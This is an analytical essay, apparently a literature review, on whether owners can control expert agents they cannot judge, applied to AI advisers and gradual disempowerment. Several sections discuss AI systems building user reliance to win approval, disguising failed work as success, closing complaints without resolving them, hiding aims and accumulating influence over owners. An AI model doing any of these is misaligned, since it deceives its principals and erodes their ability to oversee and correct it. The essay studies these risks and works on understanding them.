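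Patients can rely on a surgeon's licence instead of judging her skill themselves, because other surgeons examined her before she began her career. Goldman points out that credentials ultimately depend on agreement with the people who award them, so if the established experts in a field are wrong, they will certify people who share their errors. He cites the psychologist Robyn Dawes, who argued that many mental health professionals had impressive credentials but doubtful expertise.

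Liability holds experts responsible when their work fails. Dulleck and colleagues tested its effect with 936 participants in a laboratory market for credence goods, where sellers know more than buyers about what the buyers need. A seller in such a market can do too little, do more than necessary or charge for work he never did. The experiment varied whether sellers were liable for solving the buyer's problem, whether buyers could verify which treatment they had received, whether sellers could build a reputation and whether they competed. Economic theory predicts that either liability or verifiability makes such a market efficient. In the experiment, liability was crucial, and verifiability had at best a minor effect. Reputation made little difference. Competition lowered prices and raised the amount of trade to its maximum, but it did not make the market more efficient when sellers were not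 liable.

Liability is harder to impose outside a laboratory, because a court has to be able to tell whether the expert solved the problem. Even with liability, experts can have an incentive to do the wrong work. Li, Ouyang and Zhang (2023), in *Expert Costs and the Role of Verifiability*, analyse a market in which some experts can repair a major problem more cheaply than others. With liability alone, some major problems go unsolved. If customers can also verify the type of treatment, more major problems get solved, but experts sometimes fix minor ones with expensive major treatments.

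Gottschalk, Mimra and Waibel (2020), in *Health Services as Credence Goods*, sent a test patient who needed no treatment to 180 dentists in Switzerland. More than one in four recommended treatment anyway, despite needing a licence to practise and having a local reputation to protect. Dentists with gaps in their schedules were more likely to do so, which suggests that money played a part and that these were not all honest mistakes. The number of other dentists nearby made no significant difference, much as competition failed to make the laboratory market efficient. Yet most of the dentists gave the right answer to a patient who seemed unable to detect a wrong one. A second opinion would usually have exposed an unnecessary recommendation if the dentists' errors were independent, but not if they had all learned the same bad rule at dental school.

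Reputation works only if customers discover bad work and tell others. Lupia and McCubbins cite research on lobbyists, who risk losing access to members of Congress if anyone catches them giving false information. Lobbyists need continued access to the same legislators, and their rivals are eager to expose them. A dental patient who pays for an unnecessary filling may never find out, and so can't warn others.

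### Dismissal

Shareholders can vote out directors, boards can dismiss chief executives, and voters can remove governments. They need very little knowledge to do this, because they can act just because they are unhappy with how things have gone. Experts who know they can be removed have a reason to keep these people satisfied.

Boards do use their power to dismiss chief executives, although not very precisely. *CEO Turnover and Relative Performance Evaluation* (Jenter and Kanaan, 2015) examined 3,365 changes of chief executive between 1993 and 2009 and found that boards dismissed more chief executives after bad performance, even when the cause lay outside the company. When an whole industry's performance fell from the 90th to the 10th percentile, boards were twice as likely to force out their chief executives. A single executive rarely causes an industry's slump, so boards appear to fire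 some people for bad luck. Another explanation is that downturns reveal weaknesses that went unnoticed in better times. Even if luck plays a part, executives still have a reason to avoid poor results, but they may also avoid sensible risks.

To dismiss an expert, a principal needs a replacement and a procedure that the expert does not control. British backbenchers could in principle bring down their leaders, but the leaders influenced whether backbenchers could stand for election again. So no individual member had much reason to act first, even if most would have been glad to see someone else do it.

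### Weber's dilettante and Berle and Means's shareholders

The German sociologist Max Weber doubted that formal powers of this sort gave much control. In *Economy and Society* (1922), he compares a political master facing trained officials to a dilettante facing an expert. He thought this held for parliaments, monarchs and even a people with the right to dismiss officials. His example is Frederick the Great, the eighteenth-century king of Prussia, whose decrees against serfdom failed because officials treated them as an amateur's passing ideas. Weber added that officials are partly responsible for the master's ignorance, because they keep what they know secret to protect their position.

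Lupia and McCubbins cite Weber in setting out the problem, and their solution is competition between informants. Frederick could dismiss any official, but a replacement from the same administration would probably have thought much the same way. He would have done better with a rival to the administration who wanted serfdom to end and knew enough to report what was happening on the estates.

In *The Modern Corporation and Private Property* (1932), Adolf Berle and Gardiner Means classed about 44% of the 200 largest American companies outside finance as controlled by managers who owned little of the stock. Ownership was spread among so many people that no one held enough shares to dominate a vote. Managers ran the process by which absent shareholders handed over their votes, so they could in effect choose the directors meant to supervise them. Large investment funds have since concentrated share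 ownership, which makes it easier for shareholders to organise against managers.

The shareholders in this account would be weak even if they understood the business perfectly. Someone who owns a ten-thousandth of a company bears the whole cost of investigating it and gets a ten-thousandth of the benefit. All the checks have this weakness, because they work only if someone on the principal's side finds them worth using.

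### How much control there is to lose

These doubts lead to the objection that today's principals may have much less control than the case for checks assumes. Some people who worry about gradual disempowerment describe chief executives and prime ministers as partly servants of the institutions they lead. Investors, lenders and her own managers would resist a chief executive who wanted to shrink her company for the good of its town, and she would probably never have got the job if she had talked that way. She can choose among many ways to grow the company but may not be able to pursue a different goal.

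Majorities can't reliably get their way either. Even if a large majority of citizens in a democracy wanted a company to switch off one of its data centres, property rights, courts and legislative procedure would prevent them from forcing the change quickly.

There may also be no stable majority view to carry out. Imagine three equal groups of voters with these preferences:

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
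|---|---|---|---|
| A | Hospital | Road | Tax cut |
| B | Road | Tax cut | Hospital |
| C | Tax cut | Hospital | Road |

When three groups of voters choose among a hospital, a road and a tax cut, two groups may prefer the hospital to the road, two the road to the tax cut, and two the tax cut to the hospital. Each option then loses to one of the others, so whoever sets the order of the votes can decide the result. *Bonding, Structure and the Stability of Political Parties* cites the finding that majority voting generally has no option that beats all the others, and describes how the procedures of the House of Representatives limit the choices that reach a vote.

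The objection is fair but easy to overstate. A majority that cares enough for long enough can elect legislators who change the law. Until then, the power it lacks mostly lies with other people, such as judges, property owners and organised minorities. Investors and lenders who restrain a chief executive are also people, or act for people. These examples show that people have control but share it unequally.

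If the objection is right and shareholders never chose their company's aims, AI experts cannot take that choice away from them. But people who expect owners to stay in control can then no longer use their best precedent, that laypeople have long controlled experts they could not judge. The objection also leaves open what has kept institutions tolerable for the people who depend on them. If it was not the owners' checks, perhaps it was the consciences of the staff, or the company's need for workers and customers, and replacing the staff could matter a great deal. People who fear a loss of control would have to measure it against the control shareholders actually had, rather than assume they used to get whatever they wanted.

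People seem to have real but patchy control over the experts they direct, and more of it where results are easy to see and advisers compete. Most of the Swiss dentists were honest with a patient who seemed unable to judge them, and boards do remove executives after bad results, though somewhat indiscriminately. This record is a useful precedent for AI experts only to the extent that the conditions that make each check work still hold.

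| Check | What the principal does | What the check needs |
|---|---|---|
| Judging results | Compares outcomes with promises | Visible outcomes that arrive in time, come from a source other than the expert and are numerous enough to tell skill from luck |
| Hearing rival advisers | Asks a second expert, preferably one with different interests | A second expert who is less likely to agree when the first is wrong |
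| Independent audit | Pays someone else to examine the work | An auditor with direct access to the evidence and more to lose by hiding a problem than by reporting it |
| Complaints from affected parties | Waits for an alarm and responds to it | People who notice the harm, can reach the principal and have a reason to speak |
| Licensing | Hires only people who have passed the profession's tests | Examiners who can recognise competence and do not share the candidates' errors |
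| Liability | Makes the expert pay for failure | A court that can establish the failure, and an expert with something to lose |
| Reputation | Prefers experts with a good name | Customers who discover bad work and tell others, and an expert who wants future business |
| Dismissal | Replaces the expert | An available replacement, a procedure outside the expert's control and someone who finds it worthwhile to act |

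## The argument that owners who cannot evaluate advice control in name only

Rival advisers, audits and the power to dismiss let principals govern experts they do not understand. People who expect AI to end this kind of control think that owners would keep all these powers but lose the knowledge they need to use them. Their argument runs as follows:

1. AI experts become better than people at most of the judgements an institution needs.
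2. Competition rewards the institutions that follow them.
3. Owners cannot tell good advice from bad.
4. So owners approve whatever the AI experts propose.
5. Whoever fixes the proposals fixes the outcome.

If all of this is true, owners keep the formal authority to decide and have no real influence on what their institutions do.

The argument combines ideas from writers with different worries. Kulveit and colleagues think people could lose control even if every AI system did exactly what its users asked, while Ajeya Cotra worries about AI systems that hide aims of their own. The argument fits both views because it doesn't specify the AI experts' aims. For the same reason, it leaves open whether loyal experts would be any better for their owners.

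### Better judgement and the pressure to use it

AI Impacts suggests that once cars drive themselves better than people can, human control of a car may become a disadvantage and then rare, and that the same could happen wherever people now use their judgement. AI systems could replace human judgement by being cheaper or faster, even if they are no wiser. A board might trust its human toxicologist more and still choose an AI that costs a hundredth as much and reports the same afternoon.

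*Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) collects objections to the wider argument that AI could destroy humanity or permanently ruin its future. One objection is that the fair comparison is between an AI expert and a person with the best AI tools. When AI systems learned to make pictures quickly, people using them became quick at it too. Another objection is that some tasks leave little room for improvement. No machine can beat a careful human at noughts and crosses, and the weather may be too chaotic for anyone to forecast much further ahead than is possible now.

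AI tools probably help a human expert more than they help an owner. A toxicologist who uses them may keep up with an AI toxicologist, but a director with the same tools is asking one AI system to explain another. Kulveit and colleagues expect the same difficulty in government, where people who review AI decisions may need more AI to do so.

Competition would push companies towards AI experts because strict human oversight slows a company down, and AI workers are cheap to copy, never tire and come with fewer legal obligations than employees. Firms and workers who expect automation may also stop investing in human skills, which makes automation more likely.

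This pressure is weaker where institutions face little competition. A ministry has no rival within its own country, although states compete with one another in defence and trade. A company with a patent on the only good treatment can survive a slow board for years. Grace adds that AI systems have a serious handicap as employees, because nobody understands them well enough to be sure how they will behave. Employers might therefore prefer a slightly less capable team of people and simpler tools. The handicap matters less as the gap in ability grows. If AI scientists could find drugs in half the time, a company whose board distrusted them would fall well behind rivals that used them.

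Competition can also protect owners from bad advice. If a company's AI experts steered it towards drugs that did not work, it would lose sales to better-advised companies, and its directors would see the losses even if they could not follow the science. This helps shareholders who care only about profit, but not those who want to develop a cheap antibiotic at a loss, because the market favours rivals that avoid such losses.

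### Institutions that no longer need people

Competitive pressure is one part of Kulveit and colleagues' general thesis. They argue that economies, states and cultures serve human interests fairly well for two reasons. People steer them on purpose, by voting, striking, boycotting and choosing what to buy. People also influence them without trying, because these systems cannot run without human work and cooperation. A government that needs taxpayers, soldiers and officials has to keep enough of them on its side. Kulveit and colleagues think this second kind of influence is easy to overlook because nobody has seen a society without it.

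If AI systems did the work, the unintended influence would disappear and much of the deliberate kind would weaken. For example, a strike cannot stop a factory that has no workers. Politicians might still pass laws, but AI systems would advise them on which to pass, draft the text and explain what existing law means.

Kulveit and colleagues hold that institutions have stayed in line with human interests only because they needed people. As evidence, they cite rentier states, which fund themselves from oil or similar income instead of taxing their citizens and tend to be less responsive to them. This supports the weaker claim that dependence on people matters. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and still is one, which suggests that laws and habits can outlast some of the need that helped to create them. But even the richest oil state has human police officers and clerks, so no existing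 country can show what would happen without them.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that using a healthy government to correct a runaway economy, or a healthy economy to correct a runaway government, can move the problem somewhere else. For example, if a state taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, citizens come to depend on a state that no longer depends on them.

Grace's most general objection is that arguments of this kind seem to prove too much. She rewrites the case for AI risk with corporations in place of AI systems. Corporations can do things no individual could, and they pursue goals that differ from what people in general want, yet most people do not expect them to end human civilisation. Someone might answer that corporations consist of people, who can restrain them to some extent. Grace replies that the original argument should then include this point. Kulveit and colleagues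 make human participation central to their thesis, so they largely escape the objection. But their case then depends on how much human staff restrain the institutions they work for.

### The child who hires a manager

The argument's central claim is that owners cannot tell good advice from bad. Cotra (2021), in *Why AI alignment could be hard with modern deep learning*, illustrates it with an eight-year-old heir who must hire someone to run his company. In *Accidentally teaching AI models to deceive us*, an interview with Cotra, the child sees no résumés or references and has to rely on an interview or work trial he designs himself. In the version of the analogy that AI Impacts quotes, even references may not help him.

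A child who lacks information could improve his odds by getting more, but more tests won't help him if impostors can pass them all.

Cotra's child stands for the people who train AI systems by rewarding behaviour that looks good to them, so his position is closest to an AI developer's. A drug company that buys its AI scientists relies on the developer to have selected them well, much as a hospital relies on a medical school.

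"Cannot tell" is also ambiguous. It may mean that an owner cannot judge a recommendation when she receives it, which has always been true of most shareholders and voters. Or it may mean that she will never find out whether the recommendation was right, as with a credence good. That is much worse, but it applies only to some decisions. A trial will show whether the heart drug works, but nobody will learn what the rejected kidney drug would have done.

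Experiments on persuasion give some idea of how well people judge what an AI system tells them. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a British policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI system for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. Randomly chosen laypeople shifted participants' opinions by 4.7 points compared with a chat about something unrelated. Elite debaters, including four world champions, shifted them by 8.3 points after choosing the topics and researching them for hours. AI systems shifted them by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Of the participants who had opposed a policy, 48% supported it after talking to an AI system, compared with 24–34% after talking to a human, depending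 on the group of humans.

In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a real £1 bonus to Save the Children. Professional fundraisers raised the average gift by about 7p, and an AI system raised it by about 21p.

The AI systems seem to have won by saying more. They averaged 294 words per message, compared with 54 for the debaters, and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited an AI system to human length and speed, it made about 12 claims and did no better than debaters given extra coaching. Accuracy mattered much less than quantity. Whether listeners thought a speaker had made things up was almost unrelated to the share of the speaker's claims that were false (the correlation was 0.05, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one).

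That correlation is bad news for boards, because it measures fairly directly whether laypeople can tell good information from bad. Knowing more about the issue reduced the AI systems' advantage over human persuaders only from 7.0 points to 5.4. But the participants had 15 minutes, no staff, no rival adviser and nothing to lose by being wrong. A board that limited the length of AI reports and took time over them might do better, although a board paper is very different from a chat with a stranger.

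The AI systems' effect also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later. This fading may not help a board that votes while still persuaded, or one that hears from the same adviser every month. However, the researchers had instructed the AI systems to persuade, so the experiments show that such systems can persuade people, but not whether an AI scientist would try to persuade its own board.

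Business owners who receive AI advice and risk their own money are closer to the case at hand. *Generative AI Use in Entrepreneurship* (2026) cites a field experiment in Kenya by Otis and colleagues, who used an older AI model and found that its effect on entrepreneurs' performance was uneven. Some owners may have been better than others at judging the advice, or the advice may have suited some businesses better. The experiment measured business performance, so it cannot show who was really making the decisions.

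### How approval could become a habit

An owner who cannot judge advice could still refuse all of it or choose at random. Approving it makes sense if she expects it to be good on average, which is why the principal in Aghion and Tirole's model approves proposals blindly. The argument that owners lose control also requires an explanation of why an owner who starts out approving with some care would end up approving everything.

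Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, offers a mathematical account in which the AI system can only give advice. Suppose someone asks an assistant for driving directions. The directions are usually right, so she stops checking them, and a year later she cannot find the way without them.

In the model, a share of her behaviour, ε, follows the advice. In each round she does what the latest message recommends with probability ε, and otherwise does what she would have done anyway. The share then changes:

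next ε = (1 − δ)·ε + η·(1 − ε)

The growth rate η describes how strongly a message builds reliance, and it applies only to the part of her behaviour that does not yet follow the advice. The decay rate δ describes how fast reliance fades. If growth is 0.2, decay is 0.05 and she starts with no reliance at all, the share develops like this:

| Round | Left from the round before | Added | Share that follows the advice |
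|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.95 × 0.2 = 0.19 | 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 | 0.35 |
| 3 | 0.95 × 0.35 = 0.33 | 0.2 × 0.65 = 0.13 | 0.46 |
| 10 | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.75 |
| Eventually | 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.76 | 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 | 0.8 |

At 0.8, growth and decay cancel. In general the share settles at η/(η + δ), so she ends up following nearly all the advice if reliance hardly fades. The habit also forms faster than it fades. With these numbers the share passes 0.4 in the third round, but if it has reached 0.8 and the messages then stop building reliance, it takes fourteen rounds to fall below 0.4 again.

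Oberman measures a person's power by what she can guarantee herself, whatever advice she receives. Suppose a chief executive chooses every month between a sound project worth 1 and a worthless one. On her own, she would always pick the sound project. If she follows advice 80% of the time and the adviser always recommends the worthless project, she gets the sound one in only 20% of months. She can therefore guarantee herself at most an average of 0.2 a month, compared with 1 without an adviser.

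Oberman proves that relying more on an adviser can never increase what an owner can guarantee, whatever her goals are. The proof assumes that the adviser can recommend anything the owner might have done on her own, including carrying on as before, which is realistic for an AI system that can write almost any text. Under this assumption, an adviser with more influence can always imitate one with less, so relying more on the adviser cannot improve the owner's worst case.

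An adviser may also gain from building reliance. In the model, its reward is the user's approval, and people who already rely on an adviser approve of its answers more readily. Oberman gives an example in which reliance does not decay. A message that builds reliance loses 0.1 in approval immediately and gains about 0.01 in every later round, with each round counting 5% less than the one before. In a session of 15 rounds, the first such message would gain about 0.097 over the other 14, slightly less than it loses. In a session of 16 rounds, it would gain about 0.102. With the same reward, the adviser would therefore give straightforward answers in the shorter session but start to build reliance in the longer one.

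Testing an adviser once, before use, therefore cannot show how much influence it will have later. Oberman finds that a fixed limit on how much behaviour follows the advice would also limit how much the user can no longer guarantee, and that erasing the adviser's memory often enough would remove its incentive to make the user rely on it. Neither measure would undo the results of past advice. A board could impose a limit by taking some decisions without AI advice, but Oberman points out that the people who enforce such limits may be relying on AI themselves.

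### Would a trusted human adviser be any different?

Oberman's equations apply to human advisers as well as AI. Suppose a chief executive has relied heavily on the same finance director's advice for twenty years. He could ruin her company by giving the worst possible advice, so by this measure she has lost power to him, even if he is honest and would never do it. Oberman takes this idea from the republican view that power over someone counts even when nobody uses it.

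The model does include a credit for good advice in a separate calculation of the user's overall loss. If the adviser always recommends the sound project, the chief executive gets 1 every month, and the credit offsets the loss of her guarantee. Oberman proves that reliance leaves people exposed, and how much they suffer depends on the adviser.

Anyone who claims that AI experts are more dangerous than human ones has to argue that they build reliance faster, that the reliance fades more slowly, or that they are more likely to give harmful advice. All three are plausible. A finance director advises on finance and eventually retires, while one AI system might advise on everything at any hour. Developers train AI systems partly on users' approval, which resembles the reward in Oberman's model, though a consultant who wants another contract has a similar incentive. A human adviser who wanted to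 ruin the company would probably need colleagues to cooperate.

The model also leaves out much of what people do with advice. When the chief executive does not follow advice, she acts as if she had never heard it. For example, if she is told to take a route that avoids the motorway, she cannot guess that there is a traffic jam and choose a third road. Principals who govern experts routinely draw such conclusions. The legislators in Lupia and McCubbins's model learn from a proposal by asking why this official would make it, and a board might order another test because a report is suspiciously glowing.

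Leaving out these responses makes people look more helpless in the model than they are. Reliance in the model also depends on the messages and not on how well the advice turns out, whereas a real board can lose faith in an adviser after one disaster. But the model also leaves out Oberman's point that people who think about advice can be influenced through their own reasoning, and it assumes that people never get worse at making decisions unaided, however long they go without practice.

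*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on what people do with AI advice. It covers 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, from one week in December 2025. Two of the four authors worked at Anthropic. An AI system rated whether each conversation could give the user false beliefs, replace the user's own value judgements, or lead to actions at odds with the user's values.

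Serious risks were rare. The most common, a severe potential for false beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Signs that users had acted against their own values appeared in 0.018%. Some of these users sent messages Claude had written for them and later regretted it. The true figure may be higher, since people who regret following advice do not always come back to say so. Moderate or severe risks appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle but in fewer than 1% of those about software development.

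In a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe risks received more approval than average. This fits Oberman's assumption that an adviser can gain approval by making people dependent, although users who leave ratings may not be typical.

Sharma and colleagues distinguish deference from disempowerment. A patient who follows a good doctor's advice is deferring, but her beliefs can still be accurate and her actions can still express her values. The paper's figures for actual harm would not include a chief executive who approved every proposal from her AI scientists and was happy with the results, even if she had stopped making decisions herself. The low rates of actual harm are therefore reassuring about consumers who use a chatbot, but they are little evidence of who is running a company.

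### Choosing the route and choosing the destination

Even if owners approve every proposal, the AI experts may not determine the outcome. AI Impacts argues that people do not generally lose power by owning superior software. The software may make many decisions, but it makes them to carry out its owners' wishes. For example, a navigation app may choose all 60 turns of a journey while the driver chooses only the destination, but she still ends up where she wanted to go.

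The claim that AI systems will make most decisions could mean that they will choose nearly all the means, as employees already do in any large company, or that they will choose the ends. Owners lose control only in the second case. Grace also points out that one side can gain control without the other losing it. A company with excellent AI chemists can pursue cures that its owners could not have considered otherwise, so the owners may have more goals to choose from.

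But the driver with the app can say exactly what she wants and see whether she got it. Few institutions have such clear goals. Suppose the drug company's shareholders ask only for the highest possible profits. The AI experts would then decide which diseases to work on, what to charge, whether to close a factory that a town depends on and which politicians to lobby, all as means to that end. These are the decisions that people argue about most. If the shareholders asked instead for an affordable antibiotic within eight years, they would leave much less to their experts.

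Experts can also influence an institution's goals through agenda control. If they reported that no new antibiotic could work, they would remove the goal of developing one before anyone had voted on it.

A board with a veto can sometimes push back against a bad list of proposals. Suppose the kidney drug is worth 3 to the board, the heart drug is worth 8, and doing nothing is worth 0. The AI experts prefer the kidney drug and propose only that. A board that knew these values could refuse to approve anything worth less than 5, and the experts would then have to propose the heart drug or get nothing. But a board that cannot evaluate proposals does not know that the kidney drug is worth only 3, so it accepts the drug as better than nothing. Here, choosing the proposals lets the experts determine the outcome only because the board can't tell good advice from bad.

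Grace notes that AI systems may gain little power from their work if the money it earns goes to their human owners. But if the owners approve every proposal their AI experts make, the experts would not need money of their own, because they would already be directing how the company spends its money. AI Impacts quotes the researcher Richard Ngo on a similar possibility, in which AI assistants give their users biased information and take on more and more important tasks until they effectively control large corporations.

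### Whether people would notice

Owners might not realise they had lost control. Kulveit and colleagues describe a mild version of their scenario in which the economy grows, crime falls and public services improve while people have less and less influence over any of it. Someone who judged her control by how well things were going would see nothing wrong.

*Artificial Intelligence in Government* suggests that people can think a government is working better and still feel that they have less say in it. In its survey experiment, 1,198 people in the United Kingdom read about how the state handles taxes, welfare claims and bail. Some read about human officials. Others read about AI systems that did routine work and brought benefits, and some of these also read about a risk. On a scale from 1 to 7, average trust in government was 3.21 among those who read about human officials and 3.71 among those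 who read only about the benefits of AI. But the second group also felt less in control, by 0.36 points.

People who also read that the state might lose its own expertise and become dependent on AI felt a much stronger loss of control. Their average score was 5.43, compared with 4.14 for people who read about human officials. The share who felt a lack of control rose from 45% to 82%.

Participants reported their feelings about imagined governments, so the results cannot show how much control citizens really have. Nearly half of those who read about human officials already felt that they lacked control. Participants were also given a clear warning about dependence on AI. Outside the experiment, someone would have to warn voters and shareholders, and a minister or chief executive whose advisers were all AI systems might have to rely on those systems for the warning.

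## Whether a more capable agent serves its principal worse

Robin Hanson, the economist who imagined the twelve-year-old monarch, argues that nobody has shown that more capable agents generally serve their principals worse. If they did, a minister with only AI advisers would be wise to choose less capable ones.

Robin Hanson's Overcoming Bias post responds to Paul Christiano, who had described how people could lose control of society without a sudden takeover. Christiano worries that AI will be better at pursuing goals that are easy to measure. A campaign can learn by trial and error how to win a person's vote, but not how to help her work out which candidate would bring about the society she wants. As AI systems get better at pursuing what people can measure, he expects the measures to diverge from what people care about. Police would reduce complaints and create a false sense of security,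 and advisers would only make investors feel that they had done good. He also expects some AI systems to seek influence, which people might eventually be unable to take back.

An agency rent is what an agent gains beyond the pay it would need if the principal could observe its work perfectly. Hanson finds it plausible that these rents and the principal's losses grow roughly in proportion to the work. In that case, if AI doubled what a company achieved, its owners would lose about twice as much to imperfect agents and still come out ahead. He takes Christiano to mean that losses would grow so much faster than the work that people would end up worse off than before, and he knows of no research that supports this.

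Hanson notes that economists have found agents harder to manage when they can hide more of what they know and do, when results are noisy, when agents are hard to replace and when they can easily coordinate. His list does not include intelligence. Most models already assume perfectly rational agents and typically predict modest rents, so he puts the burden of argument on anyone who thinks AI agents are radically different.

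Hanson says only that researchers have not found smarter agents to be more problematic "all else equal". Outside a model, a smarter agent may also be better at hiding things, harder to replace and quicker to coordinate with others. If so, Hanson's own list includes reasons to expect trouble.

### What the economists left out

Carlier and Davidson looked through this research in 2020 and consulted several economists. They concluded that the research neither supports nor undermines Christiano's scenario.

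They also asked Christiano whether his scenario needed unusually high rents, and he said no. AI systems could earn ordinary rents, accumulate influence over many years and only later use it against people's wishes. Meanwhile, people might be richer than ever even as their share of influence over the future shrank. Agency models measure how much an agent can extract, but not what it does with the proceeds, including any harm it later does to its principal.

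The models also rarely include a principal less intelligent than her agent. Carlier and Davidson found only two papers that did. A model that assumes both parties are perfectly rational cannot show what happens when the agent is smarter, so the lack of evidence against smarter agents may just mean that few people have studied them.

Most models also assume that the principal knows everything the agent could do. Carlier and Davidson cite the computer scientist Stuart Russell's example of people asking a machine to stop the oceans from becoming more acidic. The machine invents a catalyst that works, but the reaction uses up a quarter of the oxygen in the atmosphere. An economist could write a model in which the principal is unaware of such an option, but the disaster would follow from that assumption, and the model could not show how likely the assumption is to be true.

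Finally, findings in this field are sensitive to their assumptions. A small change in how effort affects results can completely change which contract is best, so findings about sales staff may not carry over to AI scientists. Hanson replied that people could dismiss theory in any field for resting on assumptions, and that he had only said which side had the burden of proof. His reply is fair, but the owners of a drug company still have no precedent to rely on.

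### Ministers who depose their kings

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, objects that Hanson looked only at economics, where courts and rivals punish agents who abuse their position. Politics has worse cases. Edward V of England was twelve, the same age as Hanson's monarch, when his protector took the throne as Richard III and probably had him killed. Athitayawong, the ten-year-old king of Ayutthaya in what is now Thailand, had reigned for 36 days when his chief administrator deposed him. Armstrong concludes that Hanson's argument works only if institutions or rivals can stop AI agents from abusing their position, and he doubts that anyone can count on this.

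Armstrong's examples show that agents can ruin a principal, but not that more capable agents do so more often. Advisers have also deposed many adult kings, and Armstrong does not compare how often child and adult kings lost their thrones.

Some research on agency finds that abler agents are more dangerous. *Dictators and their Viziers* (Egorov and Sonin, 2011) models a ruler choosing a chief minister. A competent minister is a greater risk because he is better at telling potential plotters apart, presumably including which of them could win. Weak rulers therefore hire mediocre but loyal ministers. Threats of punishment have limited value, because a ruler can carry them out only if he survives. The political scientist Scott Gehlbach is working with two colleagues on a related model in which the agent can try to become the principal through a coup.

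The drug company's shareholders are much safer than a dictator is. If their chief scientist cheats them, he does not become the owner, and a court can still punish him. But this protection would weaken if the courts and police came to depend on the same AI systems as the company. Carlier and Davidson suggest that people would promptly stop using AI agents that they could not hold to agreements. This assumes that people would discover the problem while they could still do without the agents.

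### An agent who can make failure look like success

An example with numbers shows when ability helps the principal and when it hurts her. A scientist can work hard on a drug, at a cost to himself of 10, or he can coast at no cost. Hard work raises the chance of a visible success from 0.4 to 0.8. The company cannot see how hard he works, so it pays him a bonus, b, if the drug succeeds. It cannot fine him for failure because he has no savings, and he has no better offer elsewhere. He will work hard only if

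0.8b − 10 ≥ 0.4b

The bonus therefore has to be at least 25. On average he receives 0.8 × 25 = 20 for work that costs him 10, so his rent is 10. If the company could watch him work, it could pay him 10 and keep the other 10.

*Further Topics in Moral Hazard* (Rasmusen 2005) gives a similar example of an executive who needs a bonus of 25 and ends up with 12.5, although he would have taken the job for 5. The company could avoid paying this surplus if he could owe it 345 after a bad year. But he has no money to take, so the company can at most dismiss him.

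Now suppose a scientist who coasts has time to disguise half of his failures as successes. Coasting succeeds 0.4 of the time, and disguising half of the remaining 0.6 adds 0.3, so he appears to succeed 0.7 of the time. The condition becomes 0.8b − 10 ≥ 0.7b, so the bonus has to be at least 100. A scientist who works now receives 80 on average, and his rent is 70.

In general, if c is the cost of effort,

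rent = c × (chance of apparent success when coasting) ÷ (extra chance from working)

The formula makes it possible to compare scientists with different talents:

| Scientist | Apparent success if he works | Apparent success if he coasts | Bonus needed | Rent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.8 | 0.4 | 25 | 10 |
| Better at the work | 0.9 | 0.4 | 20 | 8 |
| Better at disguising failure | 0.8 | 0.7 | 100 | 70 |
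| Better at both | 0.9 | 0.7 | 50 | 35 |

Hanson's view fits the scientist who is better only at the work, because he produces more successes and costs the company less. The scientist who is also better at producing results that the company cannot verify appears to do just as well, but his rent is more than three times that of an ordinary scientist. Greater intelligence hurts the company only when it helps the scientist produce such unverifiable results.

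The company can also lose by giving up on good work. A real success has to be worth at least 50 to the company to justify a bonus of 25, and at least 200 to justify a bonus of 100. If the drug is worth 150 and the scientist would need a bonus of 100 to work, the company does better to pay no bonus and let the scientist coast. If coasting looked as successful as working, no bonus would be large enough to get the scientist to work.

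An audit helps even if it exposes only half of the disguised failures. Coasting then appears to succeed 55% of the time, so the bonus falls to 40 and the rent to 22. The company's average bill falls from 80 to 32, so the audit is worth buying at any price below 48.

The calculation applies to AI only up to the step where the company pays the bonus. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) argues that incentive pay, the standard remedy for managers who pursue their own interests, "has no purchase" on an artificial agent. A developer can reward an AI system during training, but this reward is only a number and costs nothing to increase, so an AI scientist would not cost the company 70 in rent. Carlier and Davidson suggest that a rent could instead take the form of extra computing power that an AI system used for its own purposes. This matters only if the system has such purposes.

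Unverifiable results remain a problem because training that rewards apparent success also rewards disguised failure. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* gives the example of an AI agent that is told to resolve customers' complaints quickly and closes them without resolving them. In the drug company, the harm to the owners from such training would be bad drugs instead of large bonuses.

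Training also lets developers try to change what an agent wants, which employers can rarely do. Rasmusen lists changing what agents want among the remedies for agency problems and says that economists have paid it little attention. Economists usually design rules for people who might cheat. Rasmusen quotes the ancient Chinese thinker Han Fei Tzu, who advised rulers to rely on firm laws because the state had hundreds of offices and hardly ten honest men to fill them. A developer who managed to train one honest AI official would not face that shortage, because the developer could copy it into every office.

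### If the AI experts are loyal

An agent does not harm its principal merely by knowing more. Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026), in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, point out that hidden information causes no loss as long as agents share the principal's aims and report truthfully. For example, loyal AI scientists would tell the board about the antibiotic.

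*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (Davidson, 2025), a set of notes that Davidson describes as very rough, applies this idea to whole societies. Davidson, who also wrote with Carlier, argues that the convincing versions of gradual disempowerment either depend on misaligned AI or end with a few people in power. Only a few countries and companies lead in AI, and perhaps dozens of people run them. If their AI systems were loyal, these people could ask a truthful and extremely capable assistant where their policies were leading. Davidson sees no reason why they would then compete so fiercely that they lost their own power.

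He accepts that everyone else could lose power once the state no longer needed their work, while the people with formal power over the state and its AI systems kept theirs. He guesses that a future in which all humans lose power despite loyal AI is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) supports his concern about concentration, arguing that people who controlled a sufficiently powerful and loyal AI system could take control of humanity in whatever way they liked, and that plausibly nobody can be trusted with so much power. Chin and colleagues note that a government can gain control at its people's expense, although several parties can also lose control at once.

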